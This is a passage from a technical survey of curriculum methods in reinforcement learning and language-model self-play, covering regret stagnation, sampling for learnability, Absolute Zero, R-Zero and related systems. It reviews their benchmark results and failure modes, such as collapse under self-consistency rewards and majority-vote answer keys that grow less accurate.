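Reaching the equilibrium can itself stop learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent scores 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. If it turns left with probability q, its average score in the first maze is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so its regret is 2 − 2q. In the second maze its regret is 2q. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when q = ½, where both equal 1, so more practice cannot lower it further.

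*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a general formula for this. An agent's expected regret on a mix of levels is its shortfall against the best single policy for that mix, plus a remainder that no policy can reduce. For an even mix of the two T-mazes, the best single policy averages 0 and perfect play on each maze would average 1, so the remainder is 1.

Suppose the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, where the highest reward is 0.9. Regret on these can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret always produces T-mazes instead. The learner is then in deadlock, although it could still improve on ordinary mazes if it saw them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The guarantee doesn't prevent it, because an agent that failed every ordinary maze would still have a worst-case regret of 1, from the T-mazes.

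The experiments used exact regret values, so that poor estimates could not explain the results. The training method was level replay, which stores randomly generated levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. When T-mazes were available, the agent trained almost exclusively on them and did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the program could blindfold the agent. The agent ended up blindfolded in most of the training levels, though it still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

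The clearest failure came in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. A correct pull scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and the program could show the agent the answer or hide it. Hiding it multiplied the scores by ten. Random guessing had a regret of about 19.7 when the answer was hidden, while regret with a visible answer was at most 2. Level replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden answers, and the agent kept guessing even when the answer was visible.

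The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, repeats the regret game several times. After each game, it sets aside the levels the generator chose and fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in them. The next game uses only the remaining levels. At equilibrium, each further game preserves the original guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the levels that remain. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. On four simulated walking robots, ReMiDi's average scores ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for level replay.

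ReMiDi requires knowing which sequences of observations each level can produce, which is often impractical. Beukman and colleagues also designed their tests to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it had rarely caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. They say this is because one policy can sometimes do well on every level, and because practical systems measure regret too imprecisely for the problem to show up fully.

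### Estimates that miss the useful levels

By 2024, level replay had largely overtaken learned generators. The standard version, prioritised level replay, favours stored levels with high scores or that the agent has not practised for a while. A variant called ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably by encouraging more randomness and having its two agents imitate each other.

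Level replay has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed the predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, averages the difference between the agent's best score so far on the level and its predictions.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates with a laser range sensor. They gathered 2,500 levels, spread evenly across the agent's solve rate p, from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with p and had no correlation with p(1 − p), the variance of a pass/fail result. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p) but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels the agent had mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts poorly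 because it sees so little of its surroundings.

As a result, the stored levels had little left to teach. These are averages over training, and the highest possible value of p(1 − p) is 0.25:

| Levels | Solve rate | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
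| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| Random levels with the highest p(1 − p) | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the replay stores were hardly better than random levels. The last row shows sampling for learnability, the alternative that Rutherford and colleagues proposed. In JaxNav, this method tested the agent on 5,000 random levels, trained it for 50 updates on the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), and then drew a fresh set.

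To test robustness, the researchers ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the levels where it did worst. Sampling for learnability did best on these levels in single-robot JaxNav, in the maze environment Minigrid, and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary. It also did best in multi-robot JaxNav, which was tested on a different set of levels. The advantage was mainly on hard levels. In single-robot JaxNav, the methods had similar average success across all 10,000 levels, and most methods did about equally well on Minigrid's hand-designed mazes.

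Exact regret did as well as sampling for learnability in single-robot JaxNav, as long as the researchers removed impossible levels first. This suggests that the problem there was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Scoring levels by p(1 − p) does not solve the T-maze problem either. An agent that turns at random succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so both mazes get the maximum score even though there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with pass/fail results.

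### Results since 2025

Other papers have adopted the p(1 − p) score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, uses it to choose levels. But the best score depends on the environment. Monette and colleagues found that exact regret produced the most robust agents in Minigrid, while in XLand-Minigrid their method beat earlier ones only when it used p(1 − p). They also extended p(1 − p) to tasks with graded results by combining the variation in an agent's results with a preference for levels of medium difficulty.

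Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a maze task on which sampling for learnability does poorly. They added a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so mazes that require the key are rare as well as hard. Their new regret estimate is based on drops in the agent's predicted score. If the agent predicts a score of 0.8 at one point and only 0.2 later, the drop of 0.6 adds to the estimate. Using this estimate improved level replay, but a learned generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it did better still, especially on larger grids. Building the maze in stages lets the program reward the generator for individual parts of it. Training with the generator took about four times as long as with level replay. The estimate is also zero for any level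 the agent has never solved, which excludes both impossible levels and those slightly too hard for the agent.

Outside mazes, much simpler rules can win. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination. Here are the success rates for two of the robots, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that was not used in training:

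| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random levels, all easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Level replay, p(1 − p) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
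| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Making random levels easy raised success on random terrain more than any regret method did, perhaps partly because the test terrain was also fairly easy. On structured terrain, easy levels alone did less well and adaptive methods helped more. The terrain curriculum, a standard rule in robotics, makes a level harder when at least half of 32 simulated robots succeed and easier when they cover too little ground. Across five robots and four test sets, this curriculum was best or statistically tied for best in 13 of 20 cases, compared with 11 for ACCEL and one for PAIRED. Training on random levels from the full range was never best or tied for best, even when the test used the same full-difficulty terrain.

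A learner can also stall for reasons that have little to do with its levels. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, studied level replay in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, replay kept giving high priority to levels with low solve rates and low p(1 − p), much as in regret stagnation. But the agent's network was also deteriorating. Its weights kept growing, and its predictions became less accurate at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones.

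The researchers limited the size of the network's weights and had it predict a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Performance improved, although the replay rule and the amount of practice stayed the same. When they extended training on the simplest tasks from two to five billion steps, the original agent's average reward fell while the stabilised agent's kept rising. The changes also helped agents that trained on purely random levels, so adaptive curricula are not the only cause of the problem. The evidence comes from one environment and one training algorithm, PPO, and does not establish which symptom causes the stall.

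Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, traced some plateaus to another cause, updates based on too small a sample of experience to point in the right direction. With more than a million copies of the environment running at once, their agent kept improving for a trillion steps. But when Obando-Ceron and colleagues held total practice fixed in tests on simple tasks, going from 2,048 to 4,096 copies added little, while stabilising the network helped even with 128.

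## Absolute Zero: a language model that writes its own programming tasks

The generators in the maze experiments could only fill in settings that a developer had left open. A language model can write whole problems, but it then needs a source of correct answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write short Python programs. A Python interpreter can run each program and record the result, so neither a person nor a stronger model has to supply the answer.

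### Three kinds of task from one program

Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), uses one language model as both proposer and solver. Every task is built from a program, an input and the output the program produces. Suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. AZR makes three kinds of task by hiding different parts:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
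- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Here [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3], because the interpreter only checks that the result is 12.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short message from the proposer, and writes the program. The interpreter also tests it on pairs the solver has not seen, so memorising the examples does not work.

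For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a message. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest of the initial stock.

AZR counts a new task as valid only if its program runs without an error, returns something, avoids a list of forbidden modules and gives the same output twice in a row. The last condition excludes programs that have no single correct output, such as those that draw random numbers. If a batch contains too few valid tasks, AZR fills it with old ones.

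### How AZR rewards the proposer

The solver attempts each new task eight times to estimate the solve rate, p. The proposer's reward is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise. A task the solver gets right once therefore earns 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Proposals that fail the gate earn a negative reward.

This favours harder tasks than the p(1 − p) score does, but only up to a point, because all eight attempts at a very hard task usually fail, and the task then gets no reward. If the attempts are independent, the average reward for a task with true solve rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

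A proposer with this kind of reward can run out of feedback. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found this in a theorem-proving system. When the solver's answers became nearly deterministic, its solve rates were mostly 0 or 1, and the proposer had almost nothing to learn from.

AZR's solver makes one training attempt per task, and its algorithm, which is not GRPO, compares the result with the average for all tasks of the same kind in the batch. A failed attempt at an impossible task therefore still gets a negative advantage if the solver succeeded on any of the others. The update makes that wrong answer less likely but doesn't indicate what a right one would look like.

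### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the two subject averages:

| Starting model | Coding, before → after | Mathematics, before → after | Overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
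| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, although every training task was a program. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems, which used 57,000 of them. With Llama, training on human-collected problems led to a score of 20.5, slightly higher than with AZR. Larger Qwen models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the smallest Qwen model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the other two kept improving. Each trained model has only one score, so it is unclear how much a repeat run would differ.

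The researchers tested each part of the system by removing it from the training of a general 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 46.8 with the full system. The score fell to 45.4 when the proposer was left untrained, to 43.8 when the proposer couldn't see earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when the model trained on deduction alone. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* found a similar order in its own system, where removing the store of reference tasks lowered average accuracy by 8.7 points, more than leaving the proposer untrained did.

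Several attempts to improve the tasks failed. When Zhao and colleagues required new programs to build on old ones, the model often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result. Removing comments from the programs made tasks harder but hurt performance considerably, perhaps because some tasks were impossible without hints in the comments. Choosing recent tasks as examples, instead of sampling evenly from the whole stock, led to signs of collapse. Starting from human-written programming problems raised early coding scores, but they levelled off at about the same point as without those problems, and mathematics scores were lower.

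### Does the model learn anything new?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, independently examined AZR using the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. They sampled 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and found that the proposer's tasks became harder over time, as intended. Replacing the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a 50% solve rate lowered final validation accuracy by 2%, which is further evidence that 50% is not always the best target.

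The trained models did better than the original models when each had only a few attempts at a test problem. With many attempts, the original models did better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach.

Chae and colleagues add a proof that AZR can't learn an answer to which the original model gave zero probability. However, language models rarely give any answer exactly zero probability. For very unlikely answers, the proof only limits how fast the probability can grow in a single step. If the limit were 5% per step, the probability could still grow by a factor of about 39 billion over 500 steps. The measurements are therefore better evidence of a ceiling than the proof is.

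### Removing the validity gate

AZR always ran with its gate on. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens without it. They built on AZR's code but used a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a single kind of task, predicting a program's output. They trained with GRPO in groups of 16 attempts, and varied three things:

- **The gate:** when on, it admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. When off, it admits any response the system can parse.
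- **The solver's reward:** a grounded solver gets 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The alternative is a self-consistency reward, the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not it is correct.
- **The proposer's reward:** this is always 1 minus the solve rate. A grounded proposer's solve rate counts matches with the interpreter's output, while an ungrounded proposer's counts matches with the output the proposer itself claimed.

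Here the proposer receives the maximum reward of 1 for a task the solver never gets right, whereas in AZR it receives nothing.

The researchers also built a twin task in a small language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid expression in it has exactly one output, always a whole number, and the model could not have seen the language before. These are the accuracies for both tasks:

| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Twin task |
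|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

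All three Python runs with the gate on learned, including two whose solvers were never shown a correct answer. All four runs with the gate off fell below 1%. The models split the same way on tests of predicting inputs and writing code.

Pu and colleagues report one figure per combination and task, with no repeats or error bars, so each figure appears to come from a single run. They also left out an eighth combination, an ungrounded proposer and a grounded solver with the gate on. The Python results are so far apart that chance is unlikely to explain them. The gains on the twin task are less certain because the test had 150 expressions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Pu and colleagues count 0.60 as learning but 0.58 as staying at the baseline.

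### Agreeing on a wrong answer

The runs with a self-consistency reward collapsed because a solver can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other six all give different ones. Each of the 10 earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each of the other six earns 1/16, even if one of them is correct. GRPO then makes the common answer more likely. Once all 16 attempts agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the reward no longer pushes the solver toward a different answer.

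To track this, the researchers subtracted the solver's true accuracy from its self-consistency reward. Without the gate, the difference approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers were almost perfectly consistent and almost always wrong. With the gate on and both roles ungrounded, the difference stayed small.

Why the gate prevents this is less clear, since it never gives the solver the correct answer. One plausible reason is that when a program has a single clear output, separate attempts to work it out are more likely to agree on the right answer than on any particular wrong one, which would give the right answer an early lead.

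### Programs with no stable answer

A grounded solver also collapsed on the Python task, even though it can't earn rewards by agreeing with itself. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on the arbitrary order in which it stores some collections. The recorded answer to such a program is partly accidental, so a solver that reasons correctly can still be marked wrong.

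The proposer's reward probably made this worse, because a program with unpredictable output earns close to the maximum. AZR's original rule would give nothing for a program if all eight attempts to predict its output failed. Pu and colleagues did not test that rule without the gate, so their results don't show how much of the collapse came from rewarding the proposer for impossible tasks.

On the twin task, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, because the language rules out ambiguous outputs. An expression can still be invalid, for instance if it divides by zero, but a grounded solver would then fail every attempt and GRPO would get no training signal from the group. A self-consistency reward can reinforce an answer to an invalid expression, since attempts can agree on one, and solvers trained with that reward collapsed on the twin task.

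### When a better-informed proposer speeds up the collapse

Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency reward, the run with a grounded proposer, which had access to true outputs, collapsed in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, and that a solver rewarded for agreement settles on a shared answer sooner when the programs are clean.

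The evidence for this is thin because it rests on the speed of two single runs that both ended near zero. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's claim that attempts agree most easily on ambiguous tasks. Still, the result suggests that correct information in one role does not make the whole system safe if the other role's reward does not depend on correctness.

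### A gate that leaks

The researchers then let the gate admit each failing program with a fixed probability, the leak rate, using an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency solver. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100%. According to the code release, UCSB-AI's *Survive or Collapse*, the 0% and 100% runs are the ones already in the table, so only five runs were new.

Accuracy on output prediction was 0.674 with no leak, 0.668 at a 5% leak rate and 0.651 at 20%, but 0.004 at 40%. No runs used rates between 20% and 40%, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The share of bad tasks in the training pool differs from the leak rate because it also depends on how many of the proposer's programs fail.

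The problem was detectable earlier in the training data. At a leak rate of 5%, the difference between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44, but measuring it requires correct answers, which a system that relies on self-consistency may not have. A broader set of tests showed the problem much later. At a 40% leak rate, the average across several kinds of task was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though output prediction had collapsed.

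In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict gate. The run that leaked at 5% from the start had reached 0.668. A later leak is unlikely to do more harm than an earlier one, so this may be variation between runs. If so, single runs can differ by about 0.2, which is enough to make comparisons among the working settings unreliable but far less than the drop from 0.651 to 0.004.

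### The stall that remains with a perfect gate

A strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still stopped. In the run where both roles were grounded, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was contributing new problems. From step 160 to step 440 the solver improved more slowly, mainly by practising stored problems again, and then it stagnated.

Late in the run with a strict gate and no grounding, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the training pool. The study used eight prompts per step and 16 proposals per prompt, so this amounts to roughly one new task per step. Such a run is close to deadlock because the proposer adds almost no new tasks and the stored ones gradually lose their learning signal.

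Pu and colleagues call this the proposer-capacity ceiling and attribute it to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems. They also say the pool's size was limited by how well tasks matched the solver's level, rather than by the gate. These are different explanations, and the share of proposals admitted does not distinguish between them. Letting in some failing programs did not help, as that share stayed flat at leak rates up to 20% and rose only in runs that had collapsed. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

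*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play stagnates because the supply of learnable information stops growing, not because rewards are badly tuned. The ceiling is consistent with that view, but the reward may also have contributed. A proposer rewarded most for unsolvable tasks has an incentive to propose tasks that are too hard for the solver, so AZR's original reward might have kept more proposals usable. The gate can't correct a task's difficulty, and it also lets through repetitive or artificially complex programs as long as they run and give a stable output.

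Proposed problems have stopped matching the solver's level in other systems too. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a self-play system in which one model both proposes and solves problems. When the solver role was no longer trained but the proposer still was, the proposed problems became either unsolvable or trivial, and by step 400 performance had dropped below its starting level.

*When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Allen and Stäblein, reports two kinds of failure with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles. When the proposer learned quickly, its puzzles became so easy that the solver almost always succeeded and the proposer's reward fell to zero. When it learned slowly, its puzzles were too hard, and many had no solution. Even after training on about 400,000 examples, a proposer wrote solvable puzzles only about 20% of the time. AZR avoids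 the problem of tasks with no solution because any program that runs has an output, whether or not the solver can predict it.

The students also found a bug that discarded the solvable puzzles whenever there were fewer than eight, which left the proposer without a reward on 71% of steps. Fixing it raised the solve rate to the intended range, but the solver then reached only 45.5% on new puzzles, compared with 54.7% for ordinary training on a fixed set. Each figure comes from a single run and a test of 50 puzzles.

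## R-Zero: self-written mathematics problems graded by majority vote

AZR can check an answer by running a program. Answers to mathematics problems written in ordinary language can't be checked this way, and the model that writes a problem may not have the correct answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. The proposer also uses the vote to estimate how hard the problem is.

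### One vote for both difficulty and answer

R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes questions and the frozen solver answers each one ten times. GRPO trains the proposer for five steps, using a reward based on how the answers split.
2. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions, and the solver votes on each of them.
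3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
4. GRPO trains the solver on these questions for 15 steps. An attempt earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

Let a be the share of answers that match the most common one. Before a deduction for repetition, the proposer earns

1 − 2|a − ½|

A question's reward is 1 when five of its ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and 0 when all ten agree. If all ten answers differ, the reward is still 0.2, because any one of them counts as the most common and a is then 0.1.

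Huang and colleagues justify the peak at ½ with the *p*(1 − *p*) argument, where *p* is the share of correct answers. But *a* measures agreement, which can be almost perfect while nearly every answer is wrong, as happened in the self-consistency runs without a validity gate.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder reward for the proposer, which earns 1 unless the solver's four answers all agree or all differ. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Most of that gain did not depend on training the proposer, since the model reached 93.4% and 56.3% with an untrained one. Rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format raised the linear equations score to 55.3%. All the trained scores are averages of each run's best test result, which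 somewhat inflates them.

### What a split vote can mean

Each of these made-up questions would earn R-Zero's proposer the full reward:

| Question | Ten answers | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Clear but hard | Five correct, five assorted slips | Right |
| Clear, with a tempting mistake | Five make the same mistake, four are correct, one is something else | Wrong |
| Ambiguous: how many ways can five people sit at a table? | Five say 24 (a round table), four say 120 (numbered seats), one is something else | Depends on the reading |

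Only the first is good practice. In the second, GRPO makes the mistake more likely and the four correct attempts less likely.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) includes an R-Zero question that asked for the smallest positive whole number n for which xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. No such n exists. If w is a root of x² + x + 1, then w³ = 1, so wⁿ can only be 1, w or w², but divisibility would require wⁿ to be −1. The solver is still supposed to give an answer, and if between three and seven attempts agree on the same number, the question enters training with a wrong answer as its key.

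Majority voting can also produce a wrong answer key for a clear question. Chen and colleagues show an attempt at 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.7. The solver dropped the fractional part and answered 235. If most attempts did the same, the vote would make 235 the key, and nothing inside the loop would correct it.

Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question, so the filter also acts as a rough quality check. It removes questions that produce scattered answers but keeps an ambiguous question with two popular readings, because agreement on it falls in the middle of the accepted band. Removing the filter lowered R-Zero's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7 and its mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4.

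### Scores rise while the answer key gets worse

Huang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for four rounds. The score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the last two columns show how often the majority answer matched a stronger model's answer:

| Round | Mathematics score | Key accuracy, judged by GPT-4o | Key accuracy, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
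| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points and may both be wrong, but both show a steep decline. One reason is that the questions became harder for the solver. GPT-4o marked the round 1 solver correct on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third round's.

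Unlike in deadlock, the solver has a strong learning signal throughout this decline, but a growing share of that signal rewards wrong answers. The signal stays strong because the filter admits only questions with split votes, and if the votes split evenly, the five attempts that GRPO uses give a mixed result 94% of the time.

Wrong answer keys do not fully explain the drop in round 4. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after round 1, when 70.6% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model's output less varied or amplifies the model's biases. Using a single model for both roles gave worse results. Its key accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and its mathematics score peaked after the first.

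### How the questions become alike

R-Zero scores the difficulty of each question separately, so a thousand versions of one question can all be rated ideal. If the proposer happens to write a few polynomial-divisibility questions that split the vote, GRPO makes such questions more likely in the next batch. Changing a coefficient is often enough to produce another question that splits the vote.

Language models write a fairly narrow range of tasks when given no examples. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 tasks each and measured the variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct kinds of task. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompts that drew on a set of existing tasks produced a score of 29.1. The tasks were general instructions rather than mathematics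 problems, but the results suggest that a proposer that relies on its most likely outputs produces little variety even before training narrows it further.

R-Zero penalizes repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by overlap in wording, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If a group makes up a fifth of the batch, a question in it whose answers are evenly split still earns 0.8 out of a possible 1. Even so, removing the penalty lowered the mathematics average to 45.8.

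Prompting a model for varied problems is not a reliable fix. Chen and colleagues had a model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, with instructions that the problems range from easy to hard. These problems were less varied than those a proposer wrote during training, and the solver learned less from them.

### Measuring variety and rewarding it

Mishra measured the loss of variety by counting how many of a proposer's questions fell into each of 128 fixed groups of mathematical topics. To create the groups, an embedding model converted about 12,500 existing competition problems into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm then grouped the problems. Each new question was assigned to the group with the nearest centre.

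| Proposer | Groups used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest groups | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% | 31 |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% | 13 |
| Prism, Mishra's method | 107 | 42.4% | 56 |

The last column converts Mishra's entropy figures into the number of equally used groups that would give the same entropy. R-Zero's training cut this number by more than half. One group held 951 questions, nearly all about polynomial divisibility.

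Prism adds a bonus for rarely visited groups. Its proposer earns

d × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

where d is a score for difficulty, n is a running count of questions in the group, and m is the average count over all groups. A question in an unvisited group earns six times its difficulty score, one in an average group about 2.8 times, and one in a heavily overused group little more than the difficulty score itself. The counts carry over between rounds, so the proposer can't return to an old template without a cost. Because the bonus multiplies d, a rare question of the wrong difficulty still earns nothing. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer.

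Prism outscored R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging 52.5 to R-Zero's 49.9. (Huang and colleagues give both 49.1 and 49.9 for R-Zero's third round.) The largest difference was on AMC, a set of school competition problems, where Prism scored 61.3% and R-Zero scored 57.3%.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from variety. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a re-run under identical conditions, yet all seven match Huang and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places. If they are the published scores, differences in training could explain part of the gap. Prism also changed the difficulty target from 50% agreement to 75% and rejects questions below 50%, which should also improve the answer key.

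Mishra tested the parts separately and together on 500 problems. The variety bonus alone raised accuracy from R-Zero's 79.6% to 80.5%, and the new starting point alone lowered it to 79.1%. Together they raised it to 81.0%, only seven more problems than R-Zero solved. Changing the size of the bonus by replacing the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8 gave scores below R-Zero's. Mishra measured variety with the same map that Prism's reward uses, so another map might show a smaller difference.

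### Documents, examples and a code tool

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues that a self-training loop needs information from outside. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) supplied this information from 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The solver answers without seeing the passage. Each new document pushes the proposer towards a new subject, and the answer key no longer depends on the solver's own answers.

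The proposer's reward still peaks when half the attempts succeed, but success now means matching the answer taken from the document, so a common wrong answer can no longer become the answer key. A question can still be ambiguous to a solver without the passage, and the proposer can misread the text.

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9. Liu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves and found that SPICE scored higher on all four models they tested. The advantage may be small on mathematics alone. In Mishra's comparison, SPICE averages 50.6 and R-Zero 49.9, though these scores come from separately trained systems.

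A lighter remedy is to show the proposer a few human-written problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, a system that does this and also trains the solver on medium-difficulty questions from both the human and the synthetic pools. In Mishra's comparison, R-Few averaged 49.1 or 48.6 in mathematics, depending on how many human examples it used, which was no better than R-Zero.

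*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the majority vote but let the solver run code, and rewarded the proposer for questions that led the solver to do so. Running code should prevent many arithmetic slips, though it can't settle what an ambiguous question means. Agent0 also gave questions with low agreement less weight in training, because their majority answers are more likely to be wrong. Its mathematics average was 52.5 with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 49.2 to 58.2, but giving the untrained model the code tool had already raised it to 53.2.

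### Does a well-chosen problem teach anything?

All these systems assume that a question in the right difficulty band will improve the solver. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the chosen questions were in that band. They kept the model, the chosen questions and the answer keys fixed and collected new answers. Based on the new answers, 42.0% of R-Zero's questions and 52.2% of Agent0's fell outside the band.

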